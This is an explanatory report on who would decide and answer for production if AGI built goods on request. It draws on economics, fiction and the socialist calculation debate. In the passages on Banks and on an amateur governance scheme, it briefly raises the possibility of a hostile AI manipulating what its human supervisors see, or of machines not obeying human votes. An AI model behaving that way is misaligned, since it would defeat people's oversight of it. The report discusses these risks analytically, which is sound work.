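# Governing Production Run by AGI in a Post-Scarcity Society: Who Decides What Gets Built, and Who Answers for It

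## The proposal: people describe, and AGI builds

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. Some writers expect that once such AI also directs robots and factories, it will take over most making and creating, from houses and medicines to software and films. A person would describe what they want in ordinary language, and automated systems would work out what the description means, check it, approve it, build the thing and release it. This would move a very large number of decisions from people to machines, so the proposal raises questions of government as well as wealth, although most discussion is about how much more there would be and how cheaply. Someone or something has to decide what the machines may build, who gets it when there isn't enough for everyone, and who answers for the damage when a build goes wrong.

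No society produces things this way. The idea appears in fiction, a few passages by people who run AI companies, some academic papers and amateur schemes. Discussion of it is therefore mostly argument, and the evidence comes from existing systems that resemble parts of it.

### AGI, the managing system and post-scarcity

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes the machine side in detail in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), where he avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI". Losey (2024), in *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, quotes the six traits he lists. This AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing people. It works alone on tasks for hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification when needed. It has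 no body, but it can control tools, robots and laboratory equipment. It runs at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed as millions of copies, which can work separately or together.

That is a higher standard than the definition of AGI above, which requires only human-level work in every field. The difference matters less than it seems for the question of who decides, because a system with the skill of an ordinary architect, buyer and site manager, copied many thousands of times, would be enough to run a town's building trade.

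In this report, a *managing system* is an AGI together with the machines it directs, when it plans, approves and carries out production. It combines jobs that are now usually separate. An architect plans a house, a public authority approves the plans and a contractor builds it, and each can catch the others' mistakes or refuse to go along. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025), a preprint on economic rights, describes both digital AI agents and "embodied" ones (vehicles, factory robots, drones) and treats AGI as something that makes decisions, optimises resources and executes tasks without human oversight. Whether humans oversee an AGI is a political choice, though, because the same AGI could run a workshop with or without a human inspector.

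*Post-scarcity* means a supposed condition in which the goods that meet human needs are so abundant that they are free or nearly free to everyone. The talk *The economics of transformative AI* calls the term a misnomer, because even cheap resources have prices. The proposal needs only the weaker assumption that most things people ask for cost so little that price no longer determines who gets them, whether or not scarcity could end altogether.

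Prices now keep most people from having most things, without any official having to refuse them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) supports replacing prices because markets respond to people's ability to pay, which is often very unequal. It suggests that societies with AGI might instead allocate resources according to people's genuine needs, through universal public services. That may well be fairer, but somebody would have to judge which needs are genuine, which shops have never had to do for their customers.

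### A town and three requests

In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, one AGI runs the workshops, builders and media studio. Each resident makes one request a day, so the AGI receives a little more than one every second around the clock. All but three of the day's requests are routine, such as a bookshelf, a new boiler or a game for a child's birthday.

One resident asks for a film whose hero has the face and voice of her neighbour, who has not agreed to it. Making and copying the film would use almost no resources, so the town would save little by refusing. Any harm would fall on one identifiable person, the neighbour, who may not learn about the film until other people have seen it.

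Another person asks for a house on the last free plot beside the lake. The house would be safe, but other people want the same plot, and the managing system cannot make a second one, however intelligent it is.

The third person asks for help making a biological product at home, such as a living culture of modified bacteria to treat a stomach complaint. It might help him, make him ill, or spread to people who never agreed to be exposed, and neither he nor his neighbours could tell from his description which of these to expect.

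### The request path

Every request in the town passes through eight steps: describe, interpret, check, approve, allocate resources, build, release, and monitor. In the simplest version of the proposal, the resident handles the first step and the managing system handles the other seven. The example of the lakeside house shows what each step involves.

The resident's part is to describe what she wants, such as a small wooden house by the lake with a room for her mother. Her description sets the aim, but it answers perhaps four of the hundreds of questions a builder needs answered.

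The managing system supplies the rest when it interprets the request. It has to settle the floor area, the foundations, the width of the doors (her mother may one day need a wheelchair) and whether "by the lake" means on the shore or could include the hill with a view of the water. A good system asks her about some of this. Amodei's powerful AI asks for clarification "as necessary", and the system decides when it is necessary. That power is trivial in any one case, but across a whole town it shapes what people end up with and can prevent or create conflicts. If the system suggests the hill early enough and she likes the idea, no one has to fight over the plot.

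Checking means comparing the specification with the rules and the likely effects. Whether the roof will hold snow and whether the drains will foul the lake are questions of fact, and a very capable system might answer them better than any surveyor. For the film, the check establishes whose face it is and whether that person consented. For the bacteria, it estimates whether the culture could survive outside the jar and what a malicious person could turn it into.

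Approval is separate from the check, though in an automated system it may follow within milliseconds and look like the same step. A check produces a finding, for instance that the culture has one chance in ten thousand of infecting somebody else. Approval decides whether that risk is acceptable. Biological knowledge alone cannot settle that, because it depends on how the town weighs the brewer's freedom against his neighbours' safety. Planning officers and medicines regulators make such judgements now. Under the plain proposal, the managing system would make them. Most rival versions differ at this step, giving the decision to a human official, a panel of citizens or the affected neighbours.

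The allocation step, which the film barely covers, distributes land, materials, energy and machine time. Two residents may both have approved designds for the lake, and one of them still has to go without. The resident who is refused did nothing wrong and her house design was safe, so she needs a different kind of reason from the one the brewer gets.

The system then builds to the specification, choosing suppliers, ordering the work and replacing one timber with another when the first runs short. Hardly anyone would want to vote on these choices. But a substitution can change a house enough that the approval no longer covers it, which is why building inspectors visit sites as well as reading plans.

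Release means handing over the keys, publishing the film or letting the culture leave the laboratory. It should be a separate step because the system can build something and then hold it back. The film could stay on its maker's own screen, and the bacteria could sit in a sealed room for a month of tests. Refusal becomes much harder after release. A town can demolish a house, at some cost, but it has no reliable way to recall a film that people have copied or an organism that has got into the water.

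The remaining task is monitoring. A person or a system checks whether the drains leak, where the film travels and whether anyone falls ill, and decides when the evidence justifies a repair, a recall or a ban. If the managing system also does the monitoring, it evaluates its own work.

### Rules, priorities and single requests

The decisions behind a request's path fall into three levels. *Basic rules* set what the managing system may never make. *Priorities* set how it divides scarce capacity, for example between a hospital wing and private houses. The third level is decisions on *single requests*. A town might revise its basic rules once a decade and its priorities once a year, while single requests arrive every second. The obvious division of labour, used in most schemes, is for people to set the rules and priorities and for the machine to decide single requests.

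| Request | Basic rule at stake | Priority at stake | What the single case leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film with the neighbour's likeness | May anyone use a living person's face and voice without consent? | Almost none | Does this character resemble the neighbour closely enough to count? |
| House on the last lakeside plot | May anyone build on the shore at all? | Private homes or a public beach, and whose need comes first | Which applicant gets the plot? |
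| Home-made biological product | Which organisms may nobody make at home? | Laboratory time for safety tests | Is this culture safe enough for this kitchen? |

Describing and building are hard to separate, because the system can make policy as it applies rules and handles requests. Suppose the residents adopt a rule that no film may use a person's likeness without consent. The managing system must then decide whether the rule covers a cartoon, a similar voice, or a neighbour who died two years ago. Ten thousand such rulings determine what the rule means in practice, and whoever makes them has in effect written it. The system can set priorities in a similar way. If it offers the hill to everyone who asks for the lake, the town has a policy, which nobody voted for, of keeping the shore empty.

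### Where the idea comes from

The best-known picture of such a society is the Culture, a fictional interstellar civilisation in the novels of Iain M. Banks. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994), an essay that K. MacLeod posted to an internet newsgroup at Banks's request, describes how it works. Manufacturing is automated, and human labour has become something like play or a hobby. Most people live on Orbitals, which are enormous ring-shaped habitats. At the centre of each is a Hub, where a controlling AI runs or helps to run transport, manufacturing and maintenance.

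In Banks's Culture, politics consists of referenda. Generally, anyone may propose a ballot on any issue at any time, and every citizen has one vote. When an issue concerns only part of a habitat, everyone who can reasonably claim to be affected may vote, including machines. The Hub or another supervisory machine usually carries out the result and monitors it, while humans serve as liaison officers, mostly by rota. There are hardly any laws. People who behave badly stop being invited to parties, and a drone follows a murderer for the rest of his life to prevent a second murder.

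Banks thought a planned economy could be both more productive and morally better than a market, provided ordinary citizens took a "continual, intimate and decisive" part in setting its goals and designing its plans. He wrote that real planned economies had always lacked this. Voting is therefore essential to his scheme, but the essay says little about why the machines would obey a vote they disliked, beyond describing their character. AIs design other AIs, within broad limits, to want to live and to understand and to find existence rewarding, and they happen to cooperate. The arrangement is looser on starships, where Banks says even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to their passengers. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* reads the result as a society whose AIs, the Minds, "govern the worlds" in which people live. The essay supports that reading as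 well as the view that citizens govern, because citizens make the decisions but the machines control everything needed to carry them out.

Banks also relies on a safeguard that the town lacks. He argued that ships and habitats in space can support themselves, so they can break away from a government they dislike. In his fictional history, many did so after a vote on whether to go to war. The town has only one lake, so a resident who loses the argument about it can't break away in the same way.

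Thirty years later, Amodei raised a related possibility as a real prospect in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which mentions one of the Culture novels and asks how people would live once AI does nearly all economic work. In a passage that the computer scientist Boaz Barak quotes in *All Watched Over* (2026), Amodei suggests that AI systems might give out resources to humans through a "secondary economy", based on "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". This goes further than the request path, where a managing system judges the house it approves or refuses. In Amodei's secondary economy, AI systems would judge the resident, and their judgement would determine how much she could ask for. In the town, the lakeside plot would go to whoever had earned the most by the system's standards. Barak objects that the secondary economy looks rather close to a benevolent dictator.

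Amodei offers the secondary economy with deep uncertainty, as Barak acknowledges, so it would be unfair to call it his plan. In the same essay, he suggests that the answer could be as simple as a large universal basic income, and that society may eventually need something stranger that nobody has yet envisioned well. He also doubts that AI could solve the problem of central economic planning, and he thinks governments should not hand their economic policy to an AI even if it could. He is gloomier about politics than about medicine. Losey quotes him as seeing "no strong reason" to believe that AI will by its nature advance democracy and peace. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls it "deeply unclear" whether existing social and political systems are mature enough for the power that is coming.

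Neither Banks nor Amodei provides a list of institutions and their powers. Amateurs have tried to. One anonymous forum post, drafted with AI assistance, outlines a four-part "Continuum Civic Stack" for a post-scarcity society. A "Machine Governance Protocol" would bind AI systems to legal rules on transparency, human oversight, logging and emergency overrides. The public would own the automated networks that provide universal services and would set their priorities democratically. Local assemblies would join into larger federations. Open-source software would coordinate the whole system and log every decision in a tamper-resistant public record. The scheme is not evidence that any of this would work, but it is a useful example because it is meant to cover rules, ownership, voting and records together. It gives little detail on how single requests would be handled. Somebody could inspect the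 decision about the kitchen bacteria afterwards, but the outline doesn't specify who would make it.

The author raises four doubts about the scheme, and they are more useful than the design itself. The scheme assumes that engineers can make AGI follow the rules, and the author is unsure whether that is reasonable. Competitors who accept no such limits might outcompete a society that does. Human institutions may be too slow to supervise systems that work at computer speed, however good the logs are. And a hostile AI more intelligent than people might manipulate the information its supervisors rely on. The first and last doubts concern the AI itself, but speed would remain a problem even if the AI always followed the rules, because a town that receives a request every second cannot discuss them all.

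### How far AI does such work now

Present systems cover the request path very unevenly. They do best where the product is a file. AI can already turn a written description into images, video and working software, sometimes with little human review, so the film is the nearest of the town's three requests. The bacteria are further off, because people or laboratory robots still have to make and test a design. The house is furthest. In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, the Anthropic co-founder guessed that skilled trades would be the last part of the economy to feel the effects of AGI. He predicted economic growth of 3 to 5 per cent, where some enthusiasts expect 20 to 30. *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that Clark still expects AI to spread through the economy more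 slowly than most people assume. These are one well-placed person's opinions, and the range of futures in his own company's research suggests how uncertain any forecast is. The largest missing piece is a system for general physical production, one that can take a resident's description, find the materials, direct the machines on an ordinary building site and hand over a sound house, and then do the same for a boiler or a bookshelf.

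## What stays scarce, so that someone must still decide

Suppose engineers did build such a system, and it could make a house as easily as a film. One might then expect the question of who decides to disappear, by an argument in three steps:

1. AGI makes all goods nearly free.
2. Where goods are free, nobody's wish competes with anybody else's.
3. Where wishes do not compete, there is nothing to govern.

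If all this were true, the town would need no rules or priorities, because every resident could have what they asked for and nobody would lose by it.

The nearest published version is *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1986) by the American anarchist Murray Bookchin, a collection of essays that first came out in 1971. He wrote that material scarcity had supplied the "historic rationale" for private property, class domination and the state. He thought machines that make other machines had opened the prospect of plenty for everyone, so he saw no remaining justification for those institutions. He wanted to get rid of rulers, but he expected people to go on making decisions together. He joined abundance to what he called libertarian municipalism, in which residents govern their towns directly through assemblies.

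### Land, energy and the price of a boiler

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, the economist Anton Korinek (2024) assumes that AGI will arrive and that robots will soon do any physical work people can do, but he still thinks scarcity will remain. Economists call a good scarce whenever its price is above zero, because a positive price means that using the good for one purpose leaves less for another. A good can therefore be scarce but also cheap and plentiful. A bookshelf that costs a tenth of a penny is scarce by this definition, but no town would argue over it, so we can infer little about government from scarcity alone.

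His point about relative prices matters more. A relative price is what one good costs in terms of another. Suppose a boiler costs $2,000 today and the plot by the lake costs $200,000, so the plot is worth 100 boilers. If machines cut the boiler's price to $2 and the plot's price stays the same, the plot is worth 100,000 boilers. Relative prices cannot all fall together, because when boilers get cheaper in terms of land, land gets more expensive in terms of boilers. Korinek suggests that computers, robots and human labour may become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food.

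Whether a good stays scarce depends largely on whether machines can produce more of it. They can produce more advanced Nvidia chips, to use Korinek's example. One cost about $60,000 when he was writing, partly because so little capacity existed to make it, and he was certain that the same computing power would cost much less within a few years. Machines can't make more land, though high prices encourage people to use less of it, for instance by building upwards. The town could put a tower of twenty flats beside the lake instead of one house, but somebody would have to choose the tower, and the people who liked the empty shore would lose it. Korinek also lists energy, raw materials and original works of art as scarce. People still care which *Mona Lisa* is the original, even if a copy is almost perfect.

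AI companies already face shortages of this kind. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) lists grid connections, gas turbines, transformers, water and gallium, a metal of which China refines about 99 per cent. Much of the new building is in parts of the United States that were already short of water. These shortages are only moderate evidence about a society run by AGI, because turbines and transformers are manufactured goods and a capable managing system could make more of them. Water in a dry region is more like the lakeside plot, since its supply is harder to increase.

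Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy, adds two further doubts about post-scarcity. One is that people's wants may approach satisfaction without ever reaching it. As a made-up example, if a resident's satisfaction from *x* units of goods is *x*/(*x* + 1), nine units would satisfy her 90 per cent, 99 units 99 per cent, and 999 units 99.9 per cent. Another unit always adds something, so she always has a reason to prefer one thing to another. This shows that trade-offs survive abundance, but not that they stay important. After 999 units, she has only a tenth of a per cent left to gain, and few people would want a public meeting about so small a difference.

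Their other doubt is about population. If the town's machines produce a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many residents, each person has no more than before, and ten million people live around one lake. This would be a much more serious problem, but only if the population grew that fast. Goldstein and Salib are writing about a far future in which AIs may belong to society alongside humans, and they mention how easily AI voters could reproduce. Their point is weaker over the next few decades if all the residents are human.

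### Things people want because others lack them

More production also cannot satisfy everyone when people want something because it is scarce. The economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods in "The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity", a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. He argued that no amount of growth can satisfy everyone's wish for social distinction, exclusive access or a position of leadership. For example, an AGI could not make every resident the mayor, however much it produced.

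Hirsch's definition also covers goods that crowding spoils. In *Note Biografiche*, a recollection by his sons Donald and Philip, Philip illustrates the definition with views over Sydney Harbour, which he could not afford. The lakeside plot is scarce in both ways. Only one is left, and even if the town could make a hundred more, the houses on them would ruin the quiet that people wanted.

Some experimental evidence suggests that this sort of desire is common. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Alex Imas describes a study he ran with Kristof Madarász in which people said they would pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random group of others would be unable to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they had nobody to impress. Because the exclusion was random, they could not infer anything about the product's quality from it.

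In a second study, by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints and learned how much AI had helped make them. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44 per cent to the value of human-made work but only 21 per cent to that of AI-made work. Imas thinks people regard anything an AI makes as reproducible, however few copies exist. He expects that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, rich societies will spend more on things whose value depends on a human being, such as teaching, care, hospitality and handmade objects.

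Philip Trammell, an economist whose work Imas discusses, doubts that last step. In a comment under Imas's essay, he points out that the rich seem to have spent more than the poor on human-made goods since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet they spend almost nothing on human performers because, Trammell argues, inventors kept producing other things to buy. So the spending of today's billionaires is a poor guide to what everyone would want after AGI, and the size of Imas's predicted shift is uncertain.

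A resident who asks for the only copy of something is asking the managing system to refuse it to everyone else. If two residents each want to be the sole owner of the same design, no increase in output will satisfy both, so someone has to decide whether the system may promise exclusivity at all. Scarcity in human services is easier to handle, because some of it can be left to the people directly involved. For example, a pianist with six free hours a week can choose her own pupils without a public body choosing for her.

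### Free goods that still cause conflict

Economists call a good *rival* if one person's use takes it away from others. The plot is rival, but a film file is non-rival because a thousand residents can watch it without using it up. Non-rival goods can still cause conflict, because people also clash for reasons other than wanting the same thing.

The neighbour whose face is in the film wants it not to exist, so every free copy makes her position worse. Her loss is an *externality*, a harm or benefit to people who took no part in the decision that caused it. The home-made bacteria raise the same problem. A living culture multiplies by itself, so one resident's jar leaves plenty for the others, but it may also multiply inside somebody who never asked for it.

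Perhaps the people affected could settle such things among themselves. Goldstein and Salib, following the economist Ronald Coase, describe externalities as failures of bargaining. If making a deal cost nothing, those causing harm and those suffering it would negotiate until no deal could make one side better off without making the other worse off. AI could greatly reduce the cost of making deals, and the neighbour's assistant might reach an agreement with the film-maker's before any of the film was made.

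But a bargain has to start from somebody's rights. The film-maker must persuade the neighbour to agree if she controls the use of her face; otherwise, she must persuade him to stop. Goldstein and Salib accept that if deals took almost no effort or money to make, the main question left would be who starts with which rights, and the two neighbours cannot settle that by trading. Where almost everything is free, the film-maker may also have little to offer that she could not get by asking the machine. Bargaining over the bacteria would be harder still, because nobody knows in advance whom they might infect.

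Residents can also disagree about things they have to share. One wants the street lights off at midnight to see the stars, and another wants them on so she can walk home safely. Free and plentiful electricity would not settle this disagreement, because the street cannot be dark and bright at the same time.

Sorting goods by rivalry and by their effect on others shows where a decision is still necessary.

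| | Affects only the people who asked | Also affects other people |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-rival** | A game for a child's birthday. A general freedom to ask is enough, and nobody need judge the request. | The film and the bacteria. The town needs a basic rule about consent or risk, and a ruling on whether this case breaks it. |
| **Rival** | A week in the town's only holiday cabin. The town needs a priority, such as taking turns. | A house on the lakeside plot. The town needs a rule about building there, a priority between applicants and a check on the design. |

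A bookshelf is rival, since two people can't keep the same one in separate houses, but the system can make another so easily that in practice it belongs with the birthday game. The same is true of most of the town's daily requests. The argument from abundance is largely right about these, and holding hearings on them would waste everyone's time.

Someone still has to decide which products affect only the people who use them and which affect others. A birthday game that mocks a classmate affects more than the guests, and deciding whether mockery counts as harm is already a public judgement. How a system might check for such harm is a separate problem.

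Rules can also create scarcity or remove it. Donald Hirsch observes in *Note Biografiche* that if countries agreed to a strict limit on carbon emissions, the right to emit would become a limited good that they had to share out. Similarly, if the town allowed only fifty home-grown cultures at a time for safety, the fifty-first applicant would have to wait. Intellectual property law can also make otherwise plentiful goods scarce. Korinek notes that a patent can put a life-saving treatment out of many people's reach even when producing it costs almost nothing. A managing system could make that medicine for everybody, but someone would have to decide whether to allow it.

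### Enough for everyone's basic needs

People who believe in post-scarcity could accept all this and defend an older, more modest idea. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into two classes. We feel absolute needs whatever our neighbours have, and relative needs only when satisfying them makes us feel superior to others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable. But he predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would rise four- to eightfold in a hundred years, and that the struggle for subsistence might then be solved or nearly solved. His prediction assumed no important wars and no important increase in population, so Goldstein and Salib's doubt about population would apply to it too.

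Bookchin's idea of abundance was similar. He meant having enough of what people need to live, without grinding daily toil. He thought it absurd to define post-scarcity simply as a large quantity of goods; the definition also had to include the freedom and security that those goods made possible.

Post-scarcity in this narrower sense is coherent. Every resident of a town can have a sound house, enough food and a doctor, even if the town has only one lake and one mayor and its residents argue bitterly about street lights. Post-scarcity would remove many of today's political disputes, such as who deserves housing support and who should go without treatment. The remaining disputes would be less dangerous, because an applicant who lost the lakeside plot would still have a good home elsewhere.

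Even so, basic needs do not form a fixed list. *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (2019), a text on Columbia University's economics site that shares Keynes's title, objects that people spend more and more on things like health care, which hardly anyone buys to outdo the neighbours. Medicine creates absolute needs as well as meeting them, since a patient can't lack a treatment that nobody has invented. If AGI speeds up medical research, someone will repeatedly have to decide which new treatments everyone should receive.

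A society can also produce enough for everyone without everyone getting enough. Keynes expected most people to be working about fifteen hours a week by now. *Labor's Paradise Lost*, published by Project Syndicate, says he failed to foresee that the well-off would take most of the productivity gains made since the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. AGI could make that problem worse. In *The Abundance Paradox*, S. Yash Kalash argues that once production no longer depends on labour, distribution becomes a political choice instead of a market outcome. Workers today can strike or look for another employer. People whose work nobody needs can do neither, and they depend on whoever controls the machines to keep providing their food and housing.

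## Whether a central system could know what to make

Whoever controls the machines has to choose what they make. Choosing well means knowing what people want, which materials are available and what else could be made from them. Economists have argued for over a century about whether any central body could know enough to do this for a whole economy. They call this the socialist calculation debate because it began as a dispute over whether socialist governments could replace markets with plans. AI has revived it. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) quotes Jack Ma, who founded the Chinese technology company Alibaba, predicting that big data and AI would let planners find the market's invisible hand and "finally achieve a planned economy".

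The debate mixes three problems. The computing problem is to find the best plan once the planner knows what people want and what the town has. The gathering problem is that people in workshops and kitchens hold much of this knowledge and may be unable to put it into words. The discovery problem is that some of it may not exist until people face a price and choose. A faster computer helps mainly with computing, so the case for a central system depends on how much AI can help with gathering and discovery.

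### Computing a plan

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with an article in 1920. *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) explains that he assumed the planners meant well and even had a correct list of the finished goods people needed. He thought they would still fail, because they couldn't tell which way of making those goods used up the least value. For example, a builder can use more timber and labour or more concrete and energy. Market prices put all four in the same unit, so the builder can compare them. Mises called such prices "aids to the mind". A planner who abolished the markets for labour, land, materials and machines would abolish those prices too. Some socialists had proposed counting hours of labour instead, but Mises objected that this ignored the scarcity of everything else, such as natural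 resources.

A small example shows how a computer can produce something like these prices without a market. Suppose a workshop has 100 hours of working time and 110 units of energy. A chair takes 1 hour and 2 units of energy, and a lamp takes 2 hours and 1 unit. The town counts a chair as worth 3 points and a lamp as worth 4. If the workshop makes *c* chairs and *l* lamps, it should make 3*c* + 4*l* as large as possible within two limits:

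- hours: *c* + 2*l* ≤ 100
- energy: 2*c* + *l* ≤ 110

The best plan is 40 chairs and 30 lamps, which uses all the hours and all the energy and is worth 240 points. If the workshop made only lamps, it would run out of hours after 50 of them, worth 200 points. If it made only chairs, it would run out of energy after 55, worth 165.

The calculation also gives each input a *shadow price*, which is how much the value of the best plan would rise if the workshop had one more unit of that input. With three more hours, the workshop could make two more lamps and one fewer chair, a gain of 5 points, so an hour has a shadow price of 5/3. With three more units of energy, it could make two more chairs and one fewer lamp, a gain of 2 points, so a unit of energy has a shadow price of 2/3.

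The shadow prices are useful to someone who has never seen the whole plan. Suppose a resident designs a stool that takes 1 hour and 1 unit of energy. At the shadow prices, those inputs are worth 5/3 + 2/3 = 7/3 points, so the workshop should make the stool if people value it at more than that. Mises thought only markets could provide this kind of guidance.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises's side of the debate in 1936. Critics had said that nobody could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations behind a national plan. Lange answered that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything in surplus until supply matched demand. When he looked back on this reply in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he thought a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and he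 called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age".

Lange conceded in the same essay that some economic processes were too complex for any computer. Socialist countries already distributed consumer goods through markets, and he thought planners would have to check their forecasts against what those markets did. He trusted markets less for long-term investment, because new industries create new wants. People did not demand television sets before there was a television industry. He wanted planners, rather than the computer, to set a goal, such as the fastest growth in national income, and then compute future shadow prices from it.

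Computing has become much easier since then, though nobody has computed a detailed plan for a modern economy. Dapprich and Greenwood report a 2019 projection by the computer scientist Paul Cockshott that a supercomputer could plan five years of production for 200 million products in 22 minutes. He extrapolated from test economies with few variables. In his tests and Dapprich's, the time a standard method needed grew roughly with the cube of the problem's size, so a problem twice as large would take about eight times as long. Cockshott's own method seemed to do much better. Existing models cover whole sectors rather than individual workshops, which would be harder to plan for. Even so, computing is probably the part of Mises's challenge that AI and faster machines are most likely to overcome.

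The weights are harder to set. If a chair is worth 9 points and a lamp is still worth 4, the best plan is 55 chairs and no lamps, with 45 hours left over. A computer finds this plan as easily as the earlier one, but it cannot work out from the hours and the energy whether a chair is worth 3 points or 9.

Small errors in the weights may not change the best plan. With lamps at 4 points, making 40 chairs and 30 lamps remains a best plan for any chair value from 2 to 8. The shadow prices are more sensitive. If a chair is worth 6 points, the shadow price of an hour falls from 5/3 to 2/3 and that of energy rises from 2/3 to 8/3. A designer using the old prices would try to save hours when she should be saving energy. So even if a planner has the right plan for today, wrong shadow prices can mislead people trying to improve on it.

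### Knowledge scattered among people

The example assumes that someone already knows the hours, the energy, the recipes and the weights. Hayek objected to this assumption in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He agreed that finding the best use of resources is a matter of logic once all the data are available, but he denied that a single mind could ever have the data for a whole society. He argued that the facts that matter are often local and temporary, such as a machine standing half idle or a ship with room in its hold. Statistics tend to lose such facts because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may matter to a particular decision.

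Hayek thought prices let people use knowledge they did not have. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and people who use tin buy less of it. They don't need to know why the price rose, because they would respond in the same way if someone had found a new use for tin. Each buyer also decides how to economise, and can use details of her own work that no central office has recorded.

Some of this argument depends on the technology of 1945. A managing system with sensors in every workshop could detect the idle machine before its owner noticed it. Sensors would help less with knowledge that people have but can't easily explain, which economists call *tacit* knowledge. A cook may know that a sauce is about to split, or that a regular customer says she likes spicy food but always leaves it on the plate.

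Chile made an early attempt at fast central reporting. Between 1971 and 1973, under President Salvador Allende, a team led by the British management consultant Stafford Beer built Project Cybersyn. State-run factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex, and software checked them for unusual changes so that managers could respond early. When lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out where supplies were short and which lorries were still running. General Augusto Pinochet's coup ended the project in 1973.

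Chile's Cybersyn tested whether a government could get news from factories quickly, though only briefly and during a political crisis. It did not compute prices or a plan for the whole economy, although *Allende's Central Planning Machine*, published by Mises Wire, a site that opposes central planning, presents it as a successor to Lange's idea. Cybersyn also did not test whether a government could learn which goods households would give up to get others, so we can't learn much about an AGI that takes requests from Cybersyn's successes or its early end.

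### How AI could favour central control

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) examines what happens to Hayek's argument if AI can turn local knowledge into data that a central office can use. Its model has a head office and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each manager puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. A manager who owns her oven can still earn something if negotiations with head office break down, so she has more reason to make that effort.

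The result depends on two numbers. The *coordination multiplier*, λ, is at least 1 and measures how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when head office can use both cafés' equipment together instead of just one café's. *Local autonomy*, α, ranges from 0 to 1 and is the share of the value of a manager's effort that she could produce without head office.

The model divides the profits as if the three parties arrived in random order and each received, on average, what its arrival added. One time in three a manager arrives last, and what she adds then is the same whoever owns the ovens. One time in six she finds only head office there. In the remaining half of cases head office has not arrived yet, so she can count only on what she could produce alone. Let *v* be the value of a little extra effort when she and head office use just her own café. Leaving out the part that ownership does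 not affect, her reward for that effort is:

- under central ownership, λ*v*/6, because she has no oven to use alone
- under local ownership, *v*/6 + α*v*/2

Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. Head office's own incentive is never weaker when it owns everything, so under this condition central ownership produces more in total. If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so coordination must make extra effort more than 60 per cent more productive to meet the condition. Central ownership can also produce more in total below the threshold if head office's effort matters enough.

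The result reverses if the managers' knowledge cannot be transferred. Suppose an oven is useless without knowledge that only its local manager has. Head office then gains nothing by owning the ovens, because a second oven is no use to it until that oven's manager joins in. Under central ownership, each manager also loses what she could have earned alone. Local ownership therefore produces more however large λ is, which is Hayek's conclusion in mathematical form.

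AI could change this by making the knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to systems that digitise old records, learn experts' habits from recordings of their work and find patterns that no person could have listed. Once head office can obtain a manager's knowledge as well as her oven, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

AI can also help head office keep track of more branches. If there are *N* similar branches and head office can handle *K* of them, central ownership is sure to produce more when

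λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For instance, with 100 branches and α at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 2.4 if head office can handle 50 branches, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. This version assumes that coordination helps every branch by the same factor, however many others take part, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge is a strong assumption.

Information can also travel from the centre to local sites. If a local café can get head office's knowledge of suppliers and recipes, it may be able to manage without head office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect centralisation to prevail where coordination matters a lot.

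Their early evidence comes mainly from American shops. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies headquarters used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop stocked. Nationally, retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. The four largest retailers' share rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

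This is decent evidence that computers let large firms take decisions away from local managers, although shops may also have grown for other reasons. It is much weaker evidence for planning a whole economy. Walmart's headquarters learned what to stock from what customers bought at posted prices, and those customers could go to another shop. The model has a similar limit, because it takes the value of the output as given. It is about who should own the ovens when everyone knows what the cakes are worth. The closest test of a machine running a shop is Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a language model made the key decisions for a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop failed to make a profit and the language model made some obviously bad choices, but it was a 2025 system, so the result is little guide to what later ones could do.

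Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that favour local decisions. AI may handle rare cases badly because it has few examples to learn from, and it may struggle to predict unusual tastes. Distance favours local control where a machine has to react in milliseconds, or on Mars, where instructions from Earth take minutes to arrive. Separate AI systems may need some authority of their own to handle events nobody planned for. The law can require a human decision, and people may prefer a human judge or pilot. Local control may also work better in turbulent periods. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical reasons for local control to apply to less of the economy as AI improves. This seems right if AGI becomes as capable as the proposal assumes, though legal requirements and preferences for human decisions need not weaken in the same way.

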